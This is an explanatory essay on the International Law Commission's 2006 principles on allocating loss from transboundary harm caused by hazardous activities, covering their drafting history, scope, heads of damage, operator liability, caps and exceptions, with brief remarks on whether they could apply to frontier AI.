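# The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on allocating loss from hazardous activities, and whether they fit frontier AI

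## What are the 2006 principles, and why were they written?

The 2006 principles on the allocation of loss are eight recommendations to governments about who should pay when a lawful but dangerous activity in one country causes damage in another. Their full title calls this "transboundary harm arising out of hazardous activities". The International Law Commission adopted them in August 2006, ending a project it had worked on, with interruptions, since 1978. Their central idea is that whoever runs the activity should pay first, even if they were not careless, and that the state where the activity takes place should make sure the money is available.

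The Commission is the United Nations body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law. It meets in Geneva. Its 2006 session lasted twelve weeks and covered topics ranging from diplomatic protection to shared groundwater, according to the Commission's *Fifty-eighth Session (2006)*. For each topic, the members appoint a special rapporteur, who writes reports and proposes wording for the others to debate. A text usually goes through two readings, and governments comment between them. The Commission cannot make law by itself. It reports to the General Assembly, where states discuss its work in the Sixth Committee, the Assembly's legal committee. The United Nations' *Review of 2006 Report Begins* (2006) describes the Commission's chairman presenting the finished principles to the Sixth Committee.

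The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) contains the eight principles and a long commentary on them. In outline:

1. The principles apply to transboundary damage from hazardous activities that international law does not prohibit.
2. A set of definitions fixes the main terms, including "operator", the person in command or control of the activity when the incident occurs.
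3. The purposes are prompt and adequate compensation for victims and protection of the environment when damage occurs.
4. Each state should make the operators of hazardous activities under its jurisdiction or control liable without proof of fault, require them to hold insurance or other financial security, and see that further money is available when that runs out.
5. After an incident, the State of origin (the state in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, the activity takes place) notifies the states at risk and sees to response measures, meaning reasonable steps to prevent, limit or repair the damage.
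6. Victims abroad should have remedies in the State of origin no worse than those open to victims at home, and states may add international claims procedures.
7. States should make every effort to conclude specific agreements for particular kinds of hazardous activity where these would provide effective arrangements.
8. Each state should adopt the laws and regulations it needs to carry out the principles, and apply them without discrimination by nationality, domicile or residence.

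The principles are recommendations and are not legally binding. Under Principle 4, states should make operators liable, but a state that never does so breaks international law only if it breaches a treaty or a customary rule on the same matter.

### State responsibility and liability

Suppose a chemical plant stands a few kilometres from a border. The government licensed it only after studying the risk to the neighbouring country, shared its findings with that country, and inspected the plant regularly. Then a valve fails, the plant explodes, and a toxic cloud drifts over the border, killing livestock and putting people in hospital.

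The law of State responsibility covers what a state owes when it breaks an international obligation, and here the government has broken none. Its duty was to take proper care. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, calls this an obligation of conduct, so a state that took the required care does not incur responsibility if harm still occurs. (Pemmaraju Sreenivasa Rao, listed as Rao in the Commission's records, was the last special rapporteur on the topic, so his history is a participant's account.) The neighbours therefore have no claim against the government, and they bear the loss themselves unless some other rule helps them.

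The International Law Commission used "liability" to mean the duty to pay for damage from an activity that international law does not prohibit, even without a breach. In the Commission's *Summary record of the 2766th meeting* (2003), one member, Mansfield, complained about the kind of situation the plant illustrates, in which lawful activities could cause catastrophic losses, but the countries concerned had no obligation to do anything if the state had met its duty of prevention. He wanted the Commission to stipulate that the loss could not fall entirely on the innocent victim and that countries must at least work out a remedy together. Under his proposal, a state that refused would incur responsibility. The principles address the same gap, but with recommendations rather than the duty Mansfield wanted.

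If the government had skipped its inspections, the neighbouring state might also have a claim under the law of State responsibility. The principles do not affect any such claim. Running the plant would still not be a prohibited activity, because the wrong would be the government's failure to supervise it.

Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove fault. The people under the toxic cloud would have to show that the explosion caused their injuries, but not that anyone had maintained the valve badly. Poor maintenance would be hard to prove from another country when the plant holds the records. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2873rd meeting* (2006), Xue, another member of the Commission, argued that strict liability was meant to secure reasonable compensation without proof of fault, and did not entitle victims to a higher standard of compensation than they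 would get from an operator who was at fault.

### From the first resolution to the split of 1997

The Commission had been working on State responsibility since 1955. Its rapporteur, Roberto Ago, concluded that this work should not cover lawful but risky activities. Pemmaraju recounts that in 1970 Ago gave space and nuclear activities as examples and argued that responsibility for risk has an entirely different basis from responsibility for wrongdoing. On 30 November 1973, the General Assembly recommended in resolution 3071 that the Commission study the matter separately at an appropriate time. The Commission added it to its programme of work in 1978 under the title "International liability for injurious consequences arising out of acts not prohibited by international law", according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities*.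 It appointed Robert Quentin-Baxter as special rapporteur on 25 July of that year, according to the International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on international liability* (1978).

Quentin-Baxter mainly wanted to help states negotiate regimes that would regulate dangerous activities without banning them. He treated the question of who pays where no such regime exists as important but secondary. His "schematic outline" of the early 1980s contained duties to inform other states of a danger and to seek agreement with them in good faith, if necessary on a fact-finding procedure. A state that skipped one of these steps would not face a legal claim for that reason alone. However, he saw one constant in the varied practice of states: a state owes other states a duty to contain, if it can, a danger that arises in its territory.

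After his death, the Commission appointed Julio Barboza in 1985, who wrote twelve reports over the next eleven years. Barboza dropped the clause that protected states from claims and began with a much stronger proposal, under which the state of origin would be strictly liable for the harm. By his tenth and twelfth reports, in 1994 and 1996, he had divided liability so that the state would be responsible for its own failure to take care, and the operator would be liable for the transboundary harm even without a wrongful act.

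In 1996 a working group under Barboza combined the material into 22 draft articles, set out in the International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability* (1996). The draft was still far from the 2006 principles. It covered both prevention and compensation, and a bracketed provision, not yet settled, extended it to activities that carried no particular risk but still caused significant harm. Compensation was mainly a matter between governments. The State of origin and the affected State would negotiate it on the principle that the victim should not bear the entire loss, weighing factors such as the care the State of origin had taken and the benefit each side drew from the activity. Victims could also sue in the State of origin without discrimination, but only under its existing law, and the draft contained no rule making the operator strictly liable.

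The Commission had no time to debate the 1996 draft in detail. In 1997 it appointed Pemmaraju Sreenivasa Rao as special rapporteur and, on the advice of a working group under Chusei Yamada, split the topic into prevention and liability. It took prevention first because that half was further along. Most states that commented wanted the liability half finished too, but according to Rao, a few, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic, preferred to abandon it.

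### The prevention articles and the return to liability

The first half became the nineteen 2001 articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities (the prevention articles). They require the State of origin to authorise a hazardous activity in advance, have its risks assessed, and notify and consult the states the activity might harm. Those states have no veto, so if talks fail, the State of origin may still go ahead.

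The principles accompany the Commission's articles on prevention and apply to the same activities. They start from the fact that accidents happen even when a state has done everything the articles require. The Commission recommended a binding convention on prevention, because it thought state practice was developed enough for one, but only a resolution endorsing the principles on liability. In 2006, one member defended keeping the two separate, arguing that breach of a prevention treaty would lead to state responsibility, whereas liability arises without a breach, and that a single instrument would invite confusion between them.

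When the Commission resumed work on liability in 2002, several members doubted that it could succeed. In the 2003 debates, Kolodkin pointed out that states had mostly failed to ratify the liability treaties of the 1990s, and that the regimes in force differed too much to yield a common one. Rosenstock feared another instrument with only a handful of supporters. Rao replied that if the Commission did only what it felt states would fully accept, it would end up doing nothing. Events since have not really settled this disagreement, because the Commission never asked states to ratify anything and so never tested whether they would.

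The Commission adopted the principles on first reading in 2004 and took them up again in 2006, after governments had commented. By then the main dispute was over form. Matheson, a member who strongly supported the text, opposed using words such as "shall" or "duty" to turn its recommendations into obligations. He thought that the principles went well beyond existing customary law, and that states had accepted such forward-looking rules precisely because nobody presented them as binding. Xue agreed that they were aspirational and noted that many existing compensation conventions had very few parties.

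Sources give different dates for the adoption of the principles. One copy of the *Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) is dated 8 August 2006, while the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) gives 11 August. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2910th meeting* (2006) largely resolves the discrepancy. On the afternoon of 8 August, the members finished the commentaries, approved the whole chapter of their report, agreed on a recommendation to the General Assembly, and thanked Rao for a text they had already adopted. The later date probably comes from the close of the session on 11 August. At the 8 August meeting, a member named Escarameia also secured a small change to the proposed recommendation. It had asked the Assembly to endorse the principles "as guidelines", which matched none of the options in the Commission's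 statute, and the members replaced those words with "in a resolution". Instead of endorsing the principles, the Assembly took note of them in resolution 61/36 and commended them to governments.

### Why the operator pays and not the state

Barboza's original plan would have been simpler for victims, because a state is easy to identify and rarely goes bankrupt. But governments and members of the Commission objected that a state should not have to pay for a lawful activity. Developing countries had a further objection, which grew out of the Bhopal disaster in India, where a chemical plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide had released poisonous gas. Under Barboza's plan, a government in India's position would have owed compensation to any neighbouring country that the gas reached, even if it neither managed the plant's risks nor had the means to find out what they were.

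Barboza tried to address this concern in 1989 by making the state of origin accountable only if it knew, or had the means of knowing, that the activity was dangerous. He later reversed the burden of proof and presumed that the state knew unless the evidence showed otherwise. Pemmaraju writes that this did not satisfy the many developing countries whose growth depended on foreign companies.

Treaty practice was similar. The International Law Commission found in its general commentary that states had accepted liability of their own essentially only for outer space activities. Governments sometimes compensate foreign victims but resist a rule that they must, so even the most familiar space example is weak support for a general rule. When the Commission was editing its commentary in August 2006, Galicki asked his colleagues to delete a reference to Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite that had crashed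 in Canada, because the Soviet Union had paid *ex gratia*, that is, as a favour and without admitting liability. Momtaz made the same point about American payments to Japanese fishermen after the nuclear tests of 1954.

Matheson's argument about binding language rests on the same resistance. If the Commission had declared that states had a duty to ensure compensation, a state would have breached that duty whenever victims went unpaid, and under the ordinary rules of State responsibility it would have had to pay them itself. That would have indirectly brought back State liability for private business. Shifting liability to the operator and choosing a non-binding text both kept governments from having to guarantee compensation for every hazardous industry in their territory.

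Making the operator liable also made sense because the person in command of the activity is best placed to control the danger and also benefits from it. The polluter-pays principle, under which whoever causes pollution should bear its costs, is based on much the same idea, and the Commission called it an essential component of the scheme. But an operator may not have enough money to cover the loss. Rodríguez Cedeño proposed in 2003 that the state should be liable for whatever the operator and its insurer failed to pay promptly and in full. The Commission recommended only that states ensure additional funds are available, and did not fix how much, if anything, should come from the state's own budget.

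### The basic understandings behind the text

The general commentary lists six "basic understandings" on which the Commission proceeded. The broadest is that the scheme should be general and residual, meaning that it is not written for any one industry and offers guidance where no specific agreement applies. The scheme also leaves the rules of State responsibility unchanged.

The Commission tied the scope of the principles to that of the prevention articles, including their threshold of "significant" harm. It left out damage to the global commons, areas such as the high seas that belong to no state, because it thought such damage needed separate treatment. Matheson named some of the difficulties, including who would have standing to sue and how a court would value the damage.

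The principles reflect a compromise. The Commission did not want to stop hazardous activities, which it considered essential for economic development and beneficial to society. In return, it wanted innocent victims to receive prompt and adequate compensation, and it wanted contingency plans and response measures beyond those the prevention articles already provide for.

The operator's liability may have limits, conditions and exceptions, and a law or treaty may make someone else liable instead. The liable person or entity should be functionally in command or control of the activity, or exercise overall supervision, and so be able to answer for it as its beneficiary. The Commission also understood that several actors should share the loss, including the state where appropriate, but it declined to set the proportions. Supplementary funds become particularly important if the law caps what the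 operator owes. The state must still authorise hazardous activities in advance, use impact assessments and monitor the results.

The last understanding concerns the law that a court would apply. Claims may depend on civil or criminal liability, on common law or civil law, and on the rules that decide which country's courts and laws govern a case. The Commission did not try to harmonise these laws. It expected solutions to vary with the legal system, the type of activity and the level of economic development, and it thought states would accept the substance of the principles more readily if they could fit it into their own law.

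The Commission did not discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Lawyers have looked to the principles for it for two reasons. The Commission meant them as guidance for hazardous activities that have no specific agreement, and it chose not to list these activities because it expected new technology to soon make any list out of date.

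## Which activities and what damage do the principles cover?

The International Law Commission read four conditions into Principle 1, which sets the principles' scope in one sentence. International law must not prohibit the activity, the activity must involve a risk of significant harm, the harm must be transboundary, and it must result from the activity's physical consequences. The Commission carried all four over from its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), so much of the detail is in the commentary to those articles.

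The first condition separates the principles from State responsibility, as the chemical plant example showed, but a neighbouring state does not have to choose between the two. If it relies on the prevention articles to demand talks about a plant, it can still argue later that international law prohibits the plant altogether.

### Risk as probability and magnitude

The Commission defined risk as the combined effect of an accident's probability and the harm it would cause. It took this definition from a 1990 United Nations code of conduct on accidental pollution of rivers and lakes in Europe. An activity qualifies if it has a high probability of causing significant harm or a low probability of causing disastrous harm. An activity with a very low probability of causing significant but not disastrous harm does not qualify.

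The Commission gave no figures, but a made-up example shows how the definition works. Suppose a tannery on a border river has a 30 per cent chance each year of spilling chemicals that would kill €2 million worth of fish at farms in the next country. Over ten years, the chance of at least one spill is about 97 per cent (1 − 0.7¹⁰), and the average loss is €600,000 a year (0.3 × €2 million). The principles cover the tannery because a spill is very likely, even though it would not be a disaster.

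Suppose that a dam on the same river has a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing each year, and that a collapse would drown thousands of people across the border and cause €20 billion of damage. The chance of a collapse over fifty years is about 0.5 per cent. But the average loss is €2 million a year, more than three times the tannery's, and the principles cover the dam too. If the tannery's spill were as unlikely as the dam's collapse, its average loss would be €200 a year, and the principles probably wouldn't cover it.

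Multiplying the two numbers is one way to combine them, but the Commission did not prescribe it. It described a spectrum between its two types of activity and left cases in the middle, such as a moderate chance of serious harm, to judgement.

Whether an activity is hazardous depends on the risk a properly informed observer would see in it. An operator who underestimated the danger, or did not know of it, is still running a hazardous activity. Harm does not prove that there was a risk if no informed observer could have known of one at the time. An activity can also become hazardous later. In the International Law Commission's example, running a perfectly safe reservoir becomes a hazardous activity after an earthquake makes the reservoir dangerous. New scientific knowledge about a weakness in a structure can have the same effect.

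The principles can apply even if nobody foresaw the particular accident. In 2006 the Commission noted that damage may occur because nobody could identify the specific risk when the state first authorised the activity, and it treated the principles as covering such damage. This is consistent with requiring a foreseeable risk if the activity as a whole was recognisably dangerous, even though it went wrong in an unexpected way. Harm that builds up gradually can also qualify, but claims for it are uncommon because victims have trouble proving the cause.

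### Why there is no list of activities

While the Commission was drafting the prevention articles, some proposed an annex listing the activities covered, with states able to add or remove entries. The Commission worried that new technology would make any list outdated. More basically, it thought that danger depends mainly on the particular application, the context and the manner of operation, except for a few ultrahazardous activities, such as nuclear power and spaceflight, which mostly have special rules already. A warehouse full of explosive fertiliser may threaten nobody in a desert and a whole town beside a border, but both would fall under the same entry in a list.

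States may still write lists into treaties or their own laws. The Lugano Convention of 1993, a European treaty on liability for environmental damage, names waste incineration sites among its dangerous activities and has an annex of dangerous substances. The Commission also pointed out that the principles cover the same activities for which the prevention articles require prior authorisation. This is of limited help, because whether a state must authorise an activity depends on the same four conditions.

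An open definition lets the principles cover a new industry without amendment. It also makes coverage uncertain, because an operator or insurer cannot look up whether an activity counts and has to judge its risk first.

### What "significant" means

The principles use the word "significant" both to help decide which activities are hazardous and to set the minimum level of damage for which they recommend compensation. In the 2001 commentary, the Commission explained that significant harm is more than "detectable" but need not be "serious" or "substantial". It must have a real detrimental effect on something such as human health, industry, property, the environment or agriculture in another state, and that effect must be measurable by factual and objective standards. Countries constantly affect one another through lawful activities, and the Commission regarded effects below this level as tolerable.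 In 2006 it added that the threshold is meant to prevent frivolous or vexatious claims.

The Commission cited two arbitrations to support having a threshold. In *Trail Smelter*, about fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States, the tribunal referred to "serious consequences". In *Lake Lanoux*, between France and Spain, the tribunal referred to serious injury. Both tribunals used a stronger word than the one the Commission chose.

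Several governments still find the term "significant" too vague. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Remain Undecided about Best Use of Draft Texts* reports that in an October 2022 debate Malaysia asked for a definition, preferably from the Commission. Malaysia also objected that the prevention articles take a "one-size-fits-all" approach to very different kinds of damage. Cameroon called "risk", "harm", "probability" and "significant" subjective and wanted them to have legal rather than conceptual meanings. Iran considered the definition of "damage" controversial for similar reasons. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* (2026) lists no item on transboundary harm among those the committee concluded in its 2025–26 session, so that session did not supply the definitions.

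The Commission addressed this in its commentary two decades earlier. It conceded that "significant" is ambiguous, but held that someone has to decide each case on its facts, using a value judgement that varies with place and time. For example, people now object to levels of air and water pollution that earlier generations accepted. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out a number, because a figure that suited a fish farm would be meaningless for a nuclear accident. It does not fully answer Cameroon's complaint, because the Commission also wanted objective standards and did not explain who should make the value judgement when two governments disagree.

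Governments also disagreed about whether compensation needs a threshold at all. A United Nations summary of what they told the International Law Commission in 2002 records support for "significant harm", but also the view that no threshold was necessary, because national law generally has none for compensation. One suggestion was that any harm should be enough for a claim against an operator, and that only claims against a state should require significant harm. In a later Commission debate, a member argued that "appreciable" harm should suffice. These critics had a point, because someone injured by a local factory does not usually have to show that the injury was significant before suing.

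### Harm through physical consequences

The Commission introduced the condition about physical consequences to keep the topic manageable. It wanted to exclude harm that one state's monetary, socio-economic or similar policies cause in another, and decided that requiring physical effects across the border was the most effective way to do this. In 2006 it added trade and fiscal policies to its examples of excluded policies. If a central bank raises interest rates and investors withdraw their money from a neighbouring country, people there may lose their jobs, but neither the prevention articles nor the principles apply.

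However, the International Law Commission framed the condition more broadly than it needed to in order to exclude economic policy. The activity must have a physical quality, and the consequences must flow from that quality. Its example was a stockpile of weapons, which carries an inherent risk of disaster because the properties of the stored materials could cause an accidental explosion. If an army later fires the weapons, that is not a consequence of storing them. On this reasoning, harm that depends on somebody's later decision to use a thing seems to fall outside the principles, which makes the condition awkward to apply to software, including frontier AI.

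The loss can be financial. The Commission required physical effects across the border "which, in turn, result in significant harm", and governments pointed out in 2002 that physical consequences can lead to significant financial loss. An example would be a toxic cloud that closes a foreign airport for a week.

The words "physical consequences" appear in the first of the prevention articles but not in Principle 1 or in Principle 2's definition of "hazardous activity", which mentions only "a risk of causing significant harm". The Commission added this condition in its commentary, where it explained that the shorter wording has a similar meaning, so someone who reads only the eight principles could easily miss it. In the 2022 debate, Egypt asked for a clear definition of "physical and material consequences" and "physical harm".

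### Crossing a border, and the State of origin

Harm is transboundary if an activity under the authority of one state, the State of origin, causes it in a place under another state's authority. The two states need not be neighbours. The activity may be in the State of origin's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control.

When several states claim jurisdiction over an activity, the claim of the state where it takes place usually prevails. One exception is a foreign ship passing lawfully through a country's coastal waters, for which the ship's flag state is responsible. Jurisdiction matters most where there is no territory, as with ships on the high seas or activities in space. Control covers a state that governs a place without legal right to it. The Commission relied here on the International Court of Justice, which had held that South Africa remained accountable for Namibia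 while occupying it illegally, because liability is based on physical control, not legal title. If more than one state has jurisdiction over an activity, each must comply with the prevention articles, jointly where appropriate.

Which country is the State of origin therefore depends more on where a company operates than on its nationality. If a firm based in one country runs a refinery in a second, and the refinery poisons a river in a third, the second country is the State of origin.

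### Five heads of damage

Principle 2 defines damage as significant damage to persons, property or the environment. It names five heads of damage, that is, kinds of loss for which a victim can claim:

- loss of life or personal injury;
- loss of property or damage to it, including property that is part of the cultural heritage;
- loss or damage by impairment of the environment;
- the cost of reasonable measures to reinstate property or the environment;
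- the cost of reasonable response measures.

After the explosion at the chemical plant, the people in hospital would claim under the first category of damage and the farmers with dead livestock under the second. The remaining categories would cover a poisoned stream, the work of cleaning and restocking it, and the cost of an evacuation. Reasonable response measures, such as the evacuation, can give rise to a claim whoever takes them, including a public authority.

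Consequential economic loss is money lost as a result of an injury or of damage to property, such as the wages a patient misses, and it is treated as part of that injury or damage. Pure economic loss involves no injury or damage to the claimant's property, as when an oil slick stops short of a hotel but its guests cancel. The International Law Commission acknowledged that claims for pure economic loss had had little success in the past, but it pointed to two newer treaties, the Basel Protocol of 1999 on hazardous waste and the Kiev Protocol of 2003 on industrial accidents and shared waters. Both cover income that someone loses directly because damage to the environment interferes with an economic use of it. The Commission accepted that losses of this kind may fall under impairment of the environment, so the hotel owner could have a claim if her business depended on the beach.

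But a factory may also have to close because an accident abroad cut off its electricity without damaging the environment. The Commission did not make income lost in this way a head of damage. It wrote only that it would be reasonable to expect efforts to ensure that the victim is not left uncompensated. One reason for caution is that such losses could spread almost without limit. Lucas Bergkamp, a legal scholar whom the Commission cites, warned that indeterminate liability would make it difficult for operators to obtain proper insurance.

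### Damage to the environment itself

The principles also treat harm to nature as damage, even if no person or property suffers. Their definition of "environment" includes air, water, soil, plants, animals and the interaction between them, as well as the characteristic features of a landscape. The Commission chose a broad definition because the principles are meant to be general. But it is hard to decide who may bring a claim for harm such as dead plankton, and how much the plankton was worth.

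An Italian case dealt with both who can sue for ecological damage and how to value it. In March 1985 the Greek tanker *Patmos* collided with a Spanish tanker and spilled about 1,000 tonnes of oil, and Italy claimed 5,000 million lire for ecological damage to its territorial waters. The lower court rejected the claim, but the appeal court allowed it, holding that the state could sue as trustee for the community that benefits from the sea. Experts had tried to calculate the damage from the fish that the polluted marine life would otherwise have produced, but the court rejected their method and settled on 2,100 million lire as a fair estimate.

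The litigation over the *Amoco Cadiz*, a supertanker that polluted the coast of Brittany in 1978, had the opposite outcome. An American court ordered the oil company to pay about $85 million, including interest, but awarded nothing for the animals killed along the shore, because nobody owned them and so nobody had standing to claim for them.

The International Law Commission believed that the reluctance to compensate environmental damage was gradually disappearing. Its best evidence was the United Nations Compensation Commission, which approved $5.26 billion for environmental and public health claims from the 1991 Gulf War, including some for natural resources without commercial value. But Iraq owed that money because it had invaded Kuwait unlawfully, so the awards are a precedent for measuring environmental damage, not for making a lawful operator pay for it. The *Patmos* award is also a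 modest precedent, because it fell within the shipowner's liability limit and nobody contested it.

Claims for restoration are less controversial, because claimants can show bills. The costs must be reasonable, which the Commission took to mean not excessively out of proportion to the benefit. It quoted an American appeal court in the *Zoe Colocotroni* case, which asked what steps "a reasonable and prudent sovereign or agency" would take. The aim is to let the environment keep performing its permanent functions, not to return it exactly to its earlier state. If restoration is impossible, the money may go towards introducing equivalent natural features.

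### The purposes in Principle 3

Any limits on the operator's strict liability must be consistent with the two purposes in Principle 3, compensating victims and protecting the environment. In its commentary, the Commission also mentioned other aims, including giving operators an incentive to prevent accidents and keeping valuable industries viable. These last two aims can conflict, since a payment large enough to deter carelessness may also bankrupt a useful business.

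As guidance on the amount of compensation, the Commission said that damages should not punish the operator and that victims should recover their loss but not profit from it. That loss includes medical costs, lost earnings, pain, suffering and the loss of loved ones. In a footnote, the Commission also cited an Indian Supreme Court judgment about a gas leak, which held that a larger and more prosperous enterprise should pay more. This is hard to reconcile with measuring compensation only by the victim's loss, and the Commission did not resolve the tension.

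### Operators and victims

The operator is whoever is in command or control of the activity, which is a question of fact. The International Law Commission asked who had the use, control and direction of the thing that caused the damage. For an aircraft, the operator may be whoever was using it, or the owner if the owner had kept the right to decide where it flew. A permit holder may be an operator, and so may a parent company, particularly if it actually controls the operation. A state that runs the activity itself can also be an operator. Employees are not operators, so a worker whose mistake causes the damage does not owe the compensation.

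The operator is whoever has command or control of the activity at the time of the incident. A company that built a plant and sold it years before an explosion would not normally be the operator, even if the plant's design was at fault. Treaties can instead name the liable party. Governments negotiating the 1969 convention on oil pollution considered making the shipowner, the cargo owner or both liable, and compromised on the shipowner.

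A victim is any person, company or state that suffers damage. Groups can also be victims, as in the *Amoco Cadiz* litigation, where French municipalities sued alongside businesses and individuals. A public authority acting as trustee may claim for damage to the environment, and some legal systems also allow claims by private associations. Norwegian law, for example, lets them claim restoration costs.

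Accidents often hurt people on both sides of a border. The principles concern damage abroad, but the Commission noted that some of the compensation funds may also go to victims in the State of origin, as a 1997 convention on nuclear damage envisages.

### Why damage to the global commons is left out

If an accident kills marine life in the middle of the ocean, there may be no victim as Principle 2 defines the term. In 2002 the Commission decided to leave such damage for separate treatment, and governments disagreed about this. According to the United Nations summary, several wanted the topic to include harm beyond national jurisdiction, and one argument was that the Commission owed such a study to present and future generations. Others replied that the prevention articles did not cover such harm either, and preferred to leave the matter to national law or a later project.

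There were substantive reasons for the exclusion besides the wish to match the earlier text. In the later debate, the member who favoured "appreciable" harm also pointed out that the term "innocent victim" hardly suits the environment or the commons. Craik's *Liability for Environmental Harm to the Global Commons* raises the further problems of how to divide liability when many states and companies contribute to the harm, which losses to compensate in remote and poorly understood ecosystems, and where the money and a forum for disputes would come from.

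The exclusion depends on where the damage occurs, not where the activity takes place, and it covers only harm to the open ocean itself. If a ship leaks oil on the high seas and the oil reaches a foreign beach, the principles apply. The Institute of International Law (2023), a private association of international lawyers, noted that the prevention articles also cover damage to other states' ships and platforms on the high seas.

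The Institute of International Law has since tried to fill part of this gap. Its *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) would oblige states to take proper care to prevent significant harm to the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. The rules use the Commission's two-sided idea of risk, and they would let any state invoke the responsibility of another that breached the duty. This settles who may complain, but only against a state that has failed to take care. The rules would not make operators pay when there has been no breach. In the 2022 debate, Mexico had asked for a compensation framework of that kind for deep-sea mining, which it regards as a hazardous activity.

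## Who pays, and in what order?

Under Principle 4, the operator and its insurer should pay first, followed in some industries by a fund that all the operators pay into. If this is not enough, the State of origin should ensure that more money is available. The principle itself specifies only that the State's step comes last. The rest of the order comes from the treaties on oil, nuclear power and hazardous waste that the International Law Commission used as models.

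### The state's part

Paragraph 1 asks each state to take "all necessary measures" so that foreign victims of hazardous activities on its territory, or under its control, can obtain prompt and adequate compensation. The state need not pay the compensation itself. The International Law Commission explained that a government permitting a dangerous activity is widely expected to ensure, as part of the permission, that some mechanism exists to meet claims, but it left the choice of mechanism to each government.

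The United Nations' *Comments and observations received from Governments* (2006) collects governments' comments on a draft of this paragraph. The draft called only for "necessary measures". The Netherlands wanted stronger wording, such as "all", and the final text includes that word. The Czech Republic agreed that the state had no direct duty to compensate anyone and only had to set up a working system. But it warned that if a failed system put the state in breach of international law, victims could collect twice for the same damage. The United Kingdom considered that contravening a non-binding text could not give rise to state responsibility.

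### What "prompt" and "adequate" mean

"Prompt" concerns procedure, especially how long victims wait for a decision. The *Amoco Cadiz* litigation took 13 years and the *Trail Smelter* arbitration about 14. After Bhopal, the parties litigated in India for more than five years without beginning pretrial discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence. The Commission mentioned proposals for special environmental courts, which New Zealand and Australia already had, but set no time limit.

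The International Law Commission wrote that compensation may be adequate "even if it is less than full", provided that the process was fair and the amount is not arbitrary and grossly disproportionate to the damage. Adequate compensation can be a court award or a lump sum that the operator or the State of origin negotiates with the victims or their government.

The principles accept less than full compensation because harm can occur without anyone having done anything wrong. When a state breaks international law, it must as far as possible wipe out all the consequences, a standard set by an international court in the *Chorzów Factory* case in the 1920s. The Commission considered this standard useful for comparison but did not apply it to lawful activities. The chapter *Purposes of, and Approaches to, International Liability* explains the difference in terms of justice. Full reparation corrects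 a wrong between two parties. If there was no wrong, the law has to distribute a loss among people who may all be blameless, and it can consider other interests, such as the operator's need for predictable costs.

The same chapter adds that an award of full damages is not adequate if the company cannot or will not pay it. A victim may therefore do better with a smaller sum from an insurer than with a large judgment against a bankrupt company.

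Still, the test of adequacy is lenient. India first claimed more than $1 billion for Bhopal and settled with Union Carbide for $470 million. The Commission cited this settlement as an example of a lump sum without saying whether it was adequate, and its definition does not clearly rule it out. In 2006 the Netherlands proposed a firmer reading, under which victims abroad should get at least as much as victims at home, and compensation should also meet an objective minimum where the home country's law is poorly developed. The principles require equal treatment but set no minimum.

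### Liability without proof of fault

Under paragraph 2, the state's measures should include imposing liability on the operator "or, where appropriate, other person or entity", without requiring proof of fault. One reason is that the operator profits from the risk. The Commission also thought it unjust to make victims prove negligence when the technology is complex and the industry keeps its details secret.

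The liable party need not be the operator, because the Commission cared more about who could best control the risk or pay for the damage. Under the 1992 treaty on oil pollution, the shipowner is liable rather than the charterer, even if the charterer was running the ship. The Basel Protocol on hazardous waste makes the generator, exporter, importer and disposer potentially liable at different stages of a shipment. The Netherlands pointed out that victims are best off if they can hold a single party liable, since they then know whom to sue.

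The United Kingdom objected to strict liability as a general rule. It had accepted strict liability in particular fields, including some ultrahazardous activities, and wanted the principles to endorse it only where appropriate. The Commission's 1996 working group had also hesitated to apply strict liability to everything within the scope of the topic. In its final commentary, the Commission concedes that there may be a better case for fault-based liability where an activity is "not dangerous" but still carries a risk of significant harm. This is hard to reconcile with Principle 2, which defines a hazardous activity as one that involves a risk of significant harm. If the United Kingdom's view had prevailed, a government could have kept fault-based liability for any industry it considered only moderately dangerous.

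Some of the confusion about paragraph 2 is only about terminology. According to the United Nations, Cameroon asked for clarification of "objective responsibility" in the Sixth Committee's 2022 debate. In 2006, the Commission had listed "objective liability" as one of several legal terms for liability without fault, and chose "should not require proof of fault" to cover them all.

Victims still have to prove causation. Mexico thought this burden too heavy and suggested in 2006 that the law should presume a causal link unless the operator disproved it. The Commission did not write that presumption into the principles. It called causation a "highly discretionary and unpredictable branch of law" and left the test to national courts. It did note that when several activities cause harm that cannot be divided among them, courts and treaties often make the operators jointly and severally liable,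 so a victim can claim the whole amount from any one of them.

### Caps and exceptions

Principle 4 uses "shall" only once, for the rule that any conditions, limits or exceptions a state attaches to the operator's liability must be consistent with Principle 3.

The most important limit is a cap, the maximum amount an operator must pay for one accident. The International Law Commission gave three justifications for caps, though it said none was self-evident: they encourage companies to stay in a dangerous but useful business, make the risk easier to insure, and are a fair exchange for liability without fault. It also accepted that a low cap could become "a licence to pollute", since the operator would save money by taking less care and leave others to bear the cost. It therefore said caps should be high enough to reflect the size of the risk and the amount of insurance operators can reasonably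 obtain.

The Basel and Kiev Protocols cap the operator's liability, while the Lugano Convention does not. Caps generally exclude interest and legal costs, and states review them regularly. For example, after the tanker *Erika* sank off France in 1999, states raised the shipowner's maximum liability under the oil pollution treaty by half, from 59.7 million to 89.77 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account.

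Most liability schemes also remove the cap if the operator was at fault. Under the Basel and Kiev Protocols, an operator whose intentional, reckless or negligent conduct contributed to the damage is liable for it without limit. Fault therefore matters again when the loss exceeds the cap. Because victims would struggle to prove fault, the Commission suggested that the law could require the operator to prove it was not negligent, or give victims access to information about the plant.

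Operators can also escape liability altogether. The usual exceptions apply if the operator took all appropriate measures and the damage resulted from:

- armed conflict, civil war or insurrection;
- an exceptional and irresistible natural event that nobody could foresee;
- compliance with a compulsory order from a public authority in the state where the injury occurred, if this was the whole cause;
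- a third party's intentional wrongdoing, if this was the whole cause.

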